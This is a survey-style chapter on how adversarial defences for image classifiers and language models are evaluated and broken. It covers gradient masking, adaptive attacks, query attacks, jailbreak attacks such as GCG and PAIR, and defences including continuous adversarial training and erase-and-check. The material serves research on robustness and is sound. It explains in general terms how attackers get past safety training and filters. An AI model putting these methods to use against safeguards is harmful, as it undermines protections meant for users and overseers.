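According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by their 2020 survey. They wanted to know whether this had solved the problem of poor evaluation.

Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Each had to illustrate a distinct idea, and where they expected two defences to fail in the same way, they kept only one. Their attacks reduced the accuracy of all thirteen substantially below what had been claimed, and left most no more robust than an undefended or baseline model. Before publishing, they contacted the defences' inventors. All but one group replied, and all who did acknowledged that the attacks worked.

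The successful attacks needed no new techniques, and each was simpler than the adaptive attack in the original paper. Most were close to plain gradient descent on a well-chosen loss. Often only one or two parts of a complicated defence mattered, and targeting those made the attack simpler and stronger. Some original papers had used a loss that could reach its optimum without causing an error, so even a perfect search could have failed. Others had taken an attack that broke an earlier defence and reused it without adapting it to the new one.

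### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed in 2015, is an early example of unintended gradient masking. It divides every class score by a temperature T before the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. One network trains at a high temperature, and a second network learns to reproduce the first one's probabilities at the same temperature. At test time the temperature returns to 1.

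On one network, the reported success rate of attacks fell from 95% to below 0.5% because the scale of the network's scores made the gradient vanish. A network trained at T = 100 learns scores about 100 times larger than usual, because they are divided by T during training. Without that division, a gap of 10 between two scores becomes a gap of 1,000. At a gap of 10, the lower class has about 0.00005 of the higher one's probability, which still gives a usable gradient. At 1,000, that ratio falls to e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which a computer rounds to zero, so the gradient is also zero.

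An attacker can reverse the effect by dividing the scores by T. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2017) introduced attacks that use the scores instead of the probabilities, and these succeeded on every image for both distilled and ordinary networks. The DLR loss in AutoAttack guards against the same problem.

### k-winners-take-all

Unlike distillation, which masked gradients by accident, the k-winners-take-all defence masked them on purpose. It keeps only the k largest values in each layer. Tramèr and colleagues explain that a slight change to the input can therefore alter which units are active throughout the network, making the predictions jump.

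For example, a layer with two units and k = 1 keeps only the larger value. If the values are 1.00 and 0.99, and the next layer multiplies them by 5 and −5, the output is 5. A perturbation that lowers the first value to 0.98 makes the second value the larger one, and the output drops to −4.95. The gradient at the original point depends only on the first unit and predicts an output of 4.9, so it gives a gradient attack no indication of the nearby drop.

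The defence's paper reported roughly 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 when the defence was combined with adversarial training. Pintor and colleagues reduced that accuracy to 9% by averaging the gradient over nearby points. Many of those points lie on the other side of a jump in the output, so the average shows where the output falls.

As with thermometer encoding, an ordinary adversarially trained network does much better than this. Tramèr and colleagues found the same in several of their thirteen cases.

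### Diffusion purification

DiffPure, from *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022), cleans each image before passing it to an ordinary classifier. It adds enough noise to drown out the adversarial perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise step by step. It needs no adversarial training, and the paper reported 70.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255.

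Attacking the whole system requires differentiating through all the denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory. The original evaluation saved memory by solving a second differential equation backwards, but this gives only approximate gradients. The defence also draws new noise for every image, which makes the gradients random.

Two 2023 papers dealt with these difficulties separately. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim ran PGD through a shortened version of the denoising process and averaged over the noise. In *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li saved memory by recomputing intermediate steps as needed. Both papers measured about 47% accuracy under attack, so roughly a third of the claimed accuracy had come from a poor search for adversarial examples. The defended network was still far more accurate under attack than an undefended one.

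*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, first published in 2024) argues that even this was too generous. It identifies further errors in how earlier attacks computed gradients, and objects to testing each adversarial image on a single random purification, because a real attacker can submit the same image again. If an image fools the system 30% of the time, there is a 97% chance that at least one of ten attempts will succeed. Taking a majority vote over many purified copies restores some robustness, but *DiffBreak* also defeats the vote, using a method adapted from attacks on image watermarks.

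The denoiser itself is not at fault, since randomised smoothing uses one in a defence with valid certificates.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) gives a classifier noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and takes predictions from several of its layers. A voting rule combines these predictions and limits the influence of any single one. The paper reported about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without adversarial training.

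It also reported that perturbations computed against the model looked to people like the attack's target class, whereas those for ordinary networks look like noise. This suggested that the model relied on the same features people do.

Later that year, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues published a re-evaluation, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, which found that the random noise and the voting rule both masked gradients severely. Standard techniques for adapting an attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62%, for the network they tested, to at most 11%, and on CIFAR-100 from 48% to at most 14%. The recognisable perturbations were real, but they showed only what the gradient looked like, not whether smaller or less obvious changes would also fool the network.

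This case is notable because it came six years after the survey of obfuscated gradients and the paper had tested its defence with AutoAttack. The defence is randomised and averages many predictions, and AutoAttack's fixed settings are not well suited to either property.

### The 2026 exchange over query attacks

A commercial image classifier may return class scores but keep its weights secret. An attacker can still attack it by submitting altered images and keeping those that lower the score of the correct class. The 2022 defence AAA tries to stop this by distorting the returned scores.

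Two groups independently broke AAA in 2026 with almost the same idea. The Pendulum attack, from *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026), alternates between lowering and raising the reported loss, as Fu and colleagues did. On CIFAR-10, it raised the success rate of Square Attack against AAA from 45.8% to 81.4%. Successful attacks took about 2,900 queries on average instead of 115, so AAA still slows attackers down. Both groups then proposed replacements, and a third defence followed.

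**Dashed Line Defense**, the replacement from Fu and colleagues, divides the true loss into intervals. Within each interval, it alternates between a reported loss that rises with the true loss and one that falls as the true loss rises. They prove that an ordinary attack on a randomised version, even with unlimited queries, succeeds with probability at most p^⌊(τ − s)/s⌋, where τ is the length of an interval, s is the most that one step of the attack can change the true loss, and p is the chance of reporting the rising version. With τ = 6, p = 0.5 and s = 0.5, the bound is one in 2,048.

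The theorem assumes that the clean image starts with a loss margin of at least τ and that every step is small. These conditions evidently often fail, since the ordinary attack succeeded on about 28% of images for one network in the experiments. Against an attacker who alternates directions, Fu and colleagues prove only a lower bound on the expected number of reversals, which is five in this example. The reversals use extra queries but don't necessarily stop the attack.

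Of the attacks tried, the most damaging was simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse image to escape a local optimum. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet images that the networks originally classified correctly.

| Network | No defence, ordinary attack | No defence, annealing | Dashed Line, ordinary attack | Dashed Line, annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 1.6% | 58.1% | 72.3% | 60.9% |
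| RegNet-Y | 3.1% | 61.5% | 76.4% | 66.3% |
| MaxViT-T | 15.1% | 78.0% | 91.0% | 81.4% |

The annealing attack is only slightly more effective against an undefended network than against a defended one. It is a weak attack in general, so the figures in the last column are little evidence of what a better adaptive attack would achieve.

**Random Logit Scaling**, proposed by Dashtbani and colleagues, multiplies all the class scores by a new random number m for every query. On one CIFAR-10 network, with m between 0.5 and 1,000, it reduced the success rate of Square Attack from 100% to 43%. In an adaptive test that averaged the scores over ten queries of the same image, the attack's success rate was still only 42.5%.

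Averaging is an inefficient way to remove a common factor, however. The defence returns the scaled scores, so dividing the difference between two of them by the difference between another two cancels m exactly. AutoAttack's DLR loss is a ratio of this kind, and an attacker who used one could in principle ignore the defence after a single query. Returning rounded probabilities instead of scores would make this harder, because a large m pushes all but one of them to zero. The adaptive tests that Dashtbani and colleagues report rely on averaging, so they don't show whether the defence would survive a ratio-based attack. They do acknowledge that it has no certificate and offers little protection against attacks that use only the predicted label.

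*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) presents the Gradient Confusion Defense, which uses a calculated distortion instead of randomness. For each query, the defence computes the gradient the attacker is trying to estimate. It then adjusts the returned probabilities to steer the attacker's estimate in a different direction, while keeping the top class the same. On CIFAR-10, the defence reduced Square Attack's success rate from 99.4% to 30.7% with at most 1,000 queries per image.

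The paper compares three defences on an ImageNet transformer, using the higher success rate of two adaptive attacks. That rate is 40.5% against AAA, 36.2% against Random Logit Scaling and 30.1% against the new defence. But neither attack was designed for the new defence. One averages repeated answers, which doesn't help against a defence that always returns the same answer. The other is the Pendulum attack, whose changes of direction suit AAA's regular waves.

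The standard Square Attack with an l-infinity budget succeeded on 33.8% of images for the same transformer, more than either adaptive version. If the adaptive tests used the same budget, the true worst case in the paper is 33.8%, and most of the lead over Random Logit Scaling disappears. When an adaptive attack does worse than the standard one, that suggests it wasn't properly adapted to the defence.

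Of the four defences, only AAA has had a clearly independent test, which it failed. Javeri and colleagues tested Random Logit Scaling, but their paper shares an author with the paper that proposed it. No outside group appears to have tested Dashed Line Defense or Gradient Confusion Defense by early October 2026. All four defences leave the predicted labels unchanged, so they can only make adversarial examples harder to find.

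### AI agents that attack defences

Breaking a defence has usually taken an expert days or weeks, which limits how many get tested. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures whether AI agents could do this work. Each agent receives a published defence with its original code and must produce adversarial images that defeat it, without human help. The benchmark also includes simpler defences, written as teaching exercises, for comparison.

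One agent broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defences. Another, with a stronger language model, broke 54% of the exercises and 21% of the real defences. Much of the difficulty with real defences seems to lie in working with untidy research code, as well as in finding the weakness. The 21% success rate is already enough to qualify Tramèr and colleagues' view that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. These results date from 2025, so they probably understate what newer models can do.

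### Why defences keep failing

Part of the explanation, as Athalye and colleagues point out, is that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does. With 8-bit colour values, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels within a budget of 8/255, which allows about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images around each original. An evaluation examines a few thousand of them, so its reliability depends on searching in the right places.

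The people who build a defence usually also choose where to search for adversarial examples against it. They may have spent months improving the defence and only a few days attacking it. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that earlier attack papers made this testing worse by presenting only the final, successful attack. Readers could copy the attack but not the reasoning that led to it, so they applied it to defences it didn't suit.

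In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) attacked their own three-layer defence for a language model that answers from retrieved documents. The defence looked effective against a known attack, cutting its success rate from 79% to 1%. But when they adapted the attack, it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% with no defence.

Publication also favours defences that mask gradients. Suppose one new training method really raises robust accuracy by two points, while another hides the gradient and, under a weak attack, appears to raise it by 30. The second is more likely to appear at a leading conference. Researchers who search for designs by trial and error, guided by accuracy under a fixed attack, can also select for masking without intending to.

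*Adversarial Example Defenses (2017)* tested combinations of weak defences, including several detectors used together, and found that they were not much harder to defeat than the individual defences. Adversarial examples for one detector often worked on others too. The three layers of *TriShieldRAG* similarly failed together because they all relied on the same retrieved documents.

### Whether the surveys are a fair sample

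Researchers have reason to attack defences that look weak, and failed attacks are rarely published. We therefore can't estimate what share of all defences is broken from the many published accounts of broken ones. This problem applies to studies of a single defence, such as the one on *Ensemble everything everywhere*.

Selection bias is less of a concern in the surveys. Carlini and Wagner selected papers by date. Athalye and colleagues included every paper that met their criteria and reported the two defences they couldn't break. Tramèr and colleagues used their own judgement, but they fixed the list in advance and published every result. They chose one defence per idea, which made their set more varied than the field and could have biased their results in either direction.

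The numbers are still too small to give a precise failure rate. Even if the nine ICLR papers were a random sample, seven failures out of nine would be compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 97%. The defences also come from a few conferences up to 2020, before AutoAttack became a standard test. A "broken" defence may only have fallen short of its claimed robustness, and Tramèr and colleagues say that some of the techniques they defeated might still improve robustness in another form.

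The surveys show that a defence paper's own robustness figures were weak evidence. Nearly all of the thirteen defences in the 2020 survey came with an adaptive evaluation by their inventors, but all thirteen proved less robust than reported. Until outsiders have tried to break a new defence that has no certificate, readers should therefore expect its accuracy under attack to be lower than its paper reports.

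### What held up

Among defences without a proof, adversarial training is the main one that has kept most of its claimed robustness. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy reported by Mądry and colleagues, and years of later attacks have lowered it by only about two percentage points. Cascade adversarial training, which reuses adversarial examples from an earlier network, fell only from 16% to 15%. The 16% was already low, and Athalye and colleagues credit the original evaluation with using a strong attack.

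The local linearity regulariser and CURE, which straighten the loss surface rather than obscure it, also survived, losing at most about three points under AutoAttack. In all these cases, the original evaluations included a thorough search for adversarial examples, and the defences gave the attacker usable gradients. Their reported robust accuracy was also much lower than that of the defences that collapsed, and not close to 80% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

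Correctly computed certificates have held within their stated terms, because no attack can refute a valid proof. The failures of certified defences described earlier came from rounding, programming errors, or attackers who changed the input more than the certificate allowed.

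## Language models and models that read both text and images

The defences described so far protect classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. A language model replies to a prompt with text of any length. Developers train it to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker looks for a prompt that produces a harmful reply anyway. The min-max objective still applies in principle. The inner problem is to find the prompt that makes a harmful reply most likely, and the outer problem is to choose weights for which even that prompt fails. In practice, researchers struggle to find the worst prompt, define which prompts the attacker may use and decide whether an attack has succeeded.

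### Discrete inputs and missing budgets

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token into an embedding, the list of numbers it computes with. An attacker with the weights can calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to an embedding, but the gradient predicts the effect of very small changes to the embedding, and replacing one token with another makes a large change.

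With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to add 20 tokens to a prompt, far fewer than the 10³⁷⁸⁰ images within 8/255 of a CIFAR-10 picture. The number of candidates therefore can't explain why the search is hard for text. PGD can search the images in small steps guided by the gradient, but text can't be changed in such small steps. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, note that people still found stronger attacks on language models than automated methods did, while the reverse was true for images.

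Text also has no agreed perturbation budget. Image classifiers need one because a large enough change to the picture, such as replacing a cat with a dog, changes the correct label. A harmful reply is unacceptable whatever the prompt was, so the attacker has no original to stay close to. Researchers therefore almost always let the attacker write anything, which makes it hard to compare defences or state provable claims.

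### Judging an open-ended answer

Whether a reply is harmful is a matter of judgement, unlike whether a classifier's answer is correct. Researchers usually leave that judgement to another language model. Rando and colleagues list several problems with such judges. Many count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if its content is harmless. An attack may also fool the judge along with the model, so that a success is recorded as a failure. And if a defence filters replies with a model similar to the judge, it removes most of the replies the judge would count as harmful, so it scores almost perfectly whether or not it is effective.

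The equivalent of clean accuracy is just as hard to measure. A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, so an evaluation also has to check whether the model still helps with an open-ended range of tasks. Companies also update their models without notice, which can make published results impossible to reproduce.

Some researchers argue the opposite, that preventing harmful replies is conceptually simpler than classifying images robustly, because the model only has to avoid one kind of behaviour. This would be true if refusing too often did not matter, but the model must still answer harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Rando and colleagues recommend that scientific work concentrate on narrow, formal subproblems, as research on norm budgets did. Both adversarial training on embeddings and certificates for bounded edits do this by defining exactly what the attacker may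 change.

### Adversarial training on word embeddings

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, moved the inner search from tokens to embeddings. The attacker may shift the embedding E(vᵢ) of each token in the prompt by a small amount:

E(v₁) + δ₁, …, E(vₙ) + δₙ, with ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε for every i

This is the same kind of problem as for images, and ten gradient steps solve it approximately. For two of the models, Mistral and Llama 2, ε was 5% of the average length of an embedding.

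The training data pair each harmful request x with a harmful reply ŷ and a refusal y, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that". For each request, the search finds the perturbation δ that makes ŷ most probable. Their method, CAT (continuous adversarial training), then minimises a weighted average of three terms:

−log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(y′ | x′)

The first term raises the probability of the refusal under attack, and the second lowers the probability of the harmful reply. The last term is the ordinary loss on a harmless request x′ with a good answer y′, and it discourages the model from refusing everything.

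The second term has no lower limit. Reducing the probability of the harmful reply from 1% to 0.1% lowers the loss by 2.3, as much as reducing it from 100% to 10%, though the first reduction matters far less in practice. In early experiments this term dominated training, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set a cutoff beyond which further reductions barely lower the loss.

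The attacker maximises only log p(ŷ | x + δ), while the trainer also tries to raise the probability of the refusal. Because their objectives differ, as in BETA, Danskin's theorem wouldn't justify the weight update even if the attacker's search were exact.

A variant called CAPO needs no harmless data. It compares the odds of the refusal against the harmful reply under attack with the original model's odds on the unperturbed prompt. The loss is

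(h − 1/(2β))²

where h is the logarithm of the ratio between those odds. With β = 0.25, the loss is lowest at h = 2, when the odds are about 7.4 times the original ones. Pushing the model further raises the loss again, which keeps it close to the original.

### Savings in compute

The main comparison is with R2D2, a 2024 method by Mazeika and colleagues that searches over real tokens during training. A pass is one forward or backward computation through the model.

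| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes per adversarial example | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Passes for the whole training run | 165.6 million | 0.23 million | 0.55 million |
| Seconds per weight update | 1,568 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The paper's headline compute saving, at least 299 times, is for CAPO. CAT uses about 708 times less compute in total than R2D2. Searching over embeddings reduces the compute needed for each adversarial example by a factor of about 128, and most of the remaining saving comes from training on fewer adversarial examples.

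### How far the robustness carries over

Robustness to shifted embeddings does not imply robustness to changed text. If two tokens had embeddings of length 1 at right angles, they would be 1.41 apart, 28 times a perturbation budget of 0.05. Training perturbations would then never turn one token into the other, and they never add tokens. Real attacks on text therefore fall outside the set that CAT trains against, and only experiments can show whether the robustness carries over to them.

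Xhonneux and colleagues tested five models with published text attacks, including GCG and PAIR. The table gives the share of harmful requests for which each attack succeeded. MT-Bench rates the quality of chat replies out of 10, and the last column counts refusals on 5,700 ordinary exam questions.

| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | MT-Bench | Exam questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, original | 25% | 40% | 8.14 | 0 |
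| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 5% | 40% | 7.39 | 20 |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 7.53 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 87.5% | 90% | 6.74 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 5.81 | 20 |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 75% | 87.5% | 7.28 | 0 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 5% | 10% | 5.51 | 217 |
| Zephyr-7B, R2D2 | 0% | 60% | 5.74 | 308 |

(The paper's text gives 40% for R2D2 under PAIR, which doesn't match its own table.)

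Some robustness carries over. CAPO training without perturbations changed GCG's success rate on a small model by only 2.5 points, so most of the gain must come from the perturbations. But the gain is uneven. CAT made Phi-3-Mini no more robust to PAIR and helped Mistral only a little. Xhonneux and colleagues describe the CAPO version of Phi-3-Mini as 100% robust to the main attacks, but another attack in their appendix succeeded 17.5% of the time.

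Each test also used only 40 requests, so even a measured success rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of about 7%. The paper reports a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG, but the p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation rests on only four models. One of the published attacks was adaptive in its original setting, but Xhonneux and colleagues ran it with its published commands and did not adapt it to CAT. They did run one standard check for gradient masking, in which the embedding attack should defeat every model when given an unlimited budget, and it did.

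The trained models also lost some usefulness. Earlier evaluations missed this kind of loss because they used the chat format to test safety but not for standard exams, where a model that refuses too much in conversation can still score well. R2D2 answered only 42.5% of 40 harmless requests phrased as commands, such as "Tell me a story", because its training data had phrased harmful requests the same way. Zephyr trained with CAT avoided most such refusals but still refused 217 exam questions, compared with 308 for R2D2.

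### Later versions of embedding training

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) offers an explanation for why robustness carries over from embeddings to text. For a simplified model, Fu and Wang prove an upper limit on the error under text attacks, and this limit falls as the embedding budget used in training grows. The error itself may not fall with it, and larger budgets generally made models less useful in the experiments of Xhonneux and colleagues. The limit also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, so Fu and Wang adjust that matrix during training and report a better balance between robustness and usefulness.

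Other methods keep the continuous search but change other parts of adversarial training. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) introduces WARDEN, which gives more weight to the hardest adversarial examples. It also describes MixAT, which adds some token-level attacks to the embedding attacks with a similar running time. Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's internal layers instead of its embeddings, and *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) develops a version that trains fewer parameters. None of these methods provides a certificate of robustness.

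### Certificates for added text

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, proved a guarantee for a narrower problem. The attacker starts with a harmful request P and may add up to d tokens, but may not alter P itself. The defence, erase-and-check, uses a safety filter that labels text as harmful or safe. For text added at the end, it works as follows:

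1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again, and continue until d tokens are gone.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter labels any of these versions harmful.

If someone adds 20 tokens to a request and d is at least 20, the version with those 20 tokens erased is the original request. If the filter classifies that request as harmful, erase-and-check must reject the prompt, whatever the 20 tokens were. The filter's detection rate on unmodified harmful requests is therefore a lower bound on the defence's detection rate under attack. Measuring this certified accuracy requires no attacks. It was 92% on 520 requests with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 requests with DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues had trained on other requests from the same collection.

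Kumar and colleagues certify only harmful prompts, because they assume that nobody wants to make a safe prompt look harmful. This gives them much stronger guarantees than randomised smoothing would.

### How the cost grows

If the added tokens can be anywhere in the prompt, the defence has to try erasing tokens everywhere. The table shows how many versions of a 40-token prompt the filter must check.

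| Where the attacker may add tokens | Up to 6 tokens | Up to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 7 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 226 | 611 |
| Scattered anywhere | 4.6 million | about 620 billion |

Covering scattered tokens quickly becomes impractical. With DistilBERT, the average time on the test prompts rose from 0.32 seconds for two tokens to 28 seconds for six. More checks also increase the chance of rejecting a harmless prompt by mistake. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of versions and its errors were independent, 611 checks would reject 46% of harmless prompts. However, errors on overlapping texts are far from independent. DistilBERT had also trained on partly erased safe prompts, and it still accepted about 98% of safe prompts with blocks of up to 30 tokens.

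Kumar and colleagues also propose faster versions without certificates. One checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts and detected more than 90% of attacked prompts in their tests. But the sample includes the shortened prompt that matches the original request only 30% of the time, so nothing guarantees a higher detection rate than that. The attack in these tests targeted the filter but didn't account for the erasures, so 90% is probably too optimistic.

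### Attackers outside the bound

A realistic attacker has no reason to stay within the certificate's limits. People who want a harmful reply don't need to hide their changes, and the text they add can be longer than the request. They can also reword the request, but Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the request for future work. Against a reworded request, the defence relies only on the filter's ordinary accuracy, which nobody has certified. Earlier certificates for text classifiers cover some rewording, but only the replacement of words with synonyms from a fixed list.

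The certificate also covers only the filter's verdict, not the language model's reply. It doesn't apply to harmful requests that the filter fails to recognise when no text has been added.

### The 2025 re-evaluation

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences for language models with adaptive attacks, which bypassed most of them more than 90% of the time. The twelve did not include CAT or erase-and-check, but the results are a reason to doubt any defence tested only with existing attacks.

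Nasr and colleagues compare their results for defences trained on existing attacks with adversarial training in vision. Training on weak or precomputed perturbations also failed in vision once attackers adapted. Only training that searched for new perturbations at every step produced meaningful robustness, and only to the kinds of perturbation it searched for. CAT searches at every step, but it searches over changes to embeddings, while the attacker changes tokens. The comparison therefore supports CAT's training method but does not show that its robustness extends to text.

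They also conclude that testing these defences is more like computer security than research on image classifiers, because experts often have to design an attack by hand for each defence. They ask developers to release defences that are simple and easy for people to query.

### Perturbed images in multimodal systems

Many current systems accept images as well as text. In these vision-language models, a network called an encoder turns pixels into features, which the language model uses to generate its reply. Pixel values can change in small steps and the encoder is differentiable, so attackers can again use small perturbations, without the obstacles that tokens create.

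Limiting how visibly an attacker can change an image also makes sense again. Gilmer and colleagues had found no convincing case in which an attacker needed an imperceptible perturbation. Zhang and colleagues, who showed in 2026 that perturbed images mislead commercial systems, argue that these systems provide such a case. People who ask a model about a picture assume that it perceives what they do, so a change they can't see gives them no reason to doubt the reply.

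Zhang and colleagues consider safety training, such as teaching a model to refuse harmful requests, irrelevant to these attacks because the model still follows its rules and answers honestly, but about something other than what the picture shows. They describe the robustness of visual features as "largely unsolved". Because they used only basic, long-known techniques, they regard their results as a lower limit on what attackers can do. They argue that nobody should present the replies of such models as authoritative until the problem is solved.

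The relevant defences were developed for image classifiers and don't transfer directly to vision-language models. Smoothing, for instance, counts votes for each class, but free-form descriptions have no fixed classes. A Lipschitz bound on the encoder could limit how far the features move, but it would not show that the written reply stays correct. Vision-language models also have to describe almost anything, and even the most robust image classifiers, which only choose from a fixed list of classes, still make many mistakes under attack.
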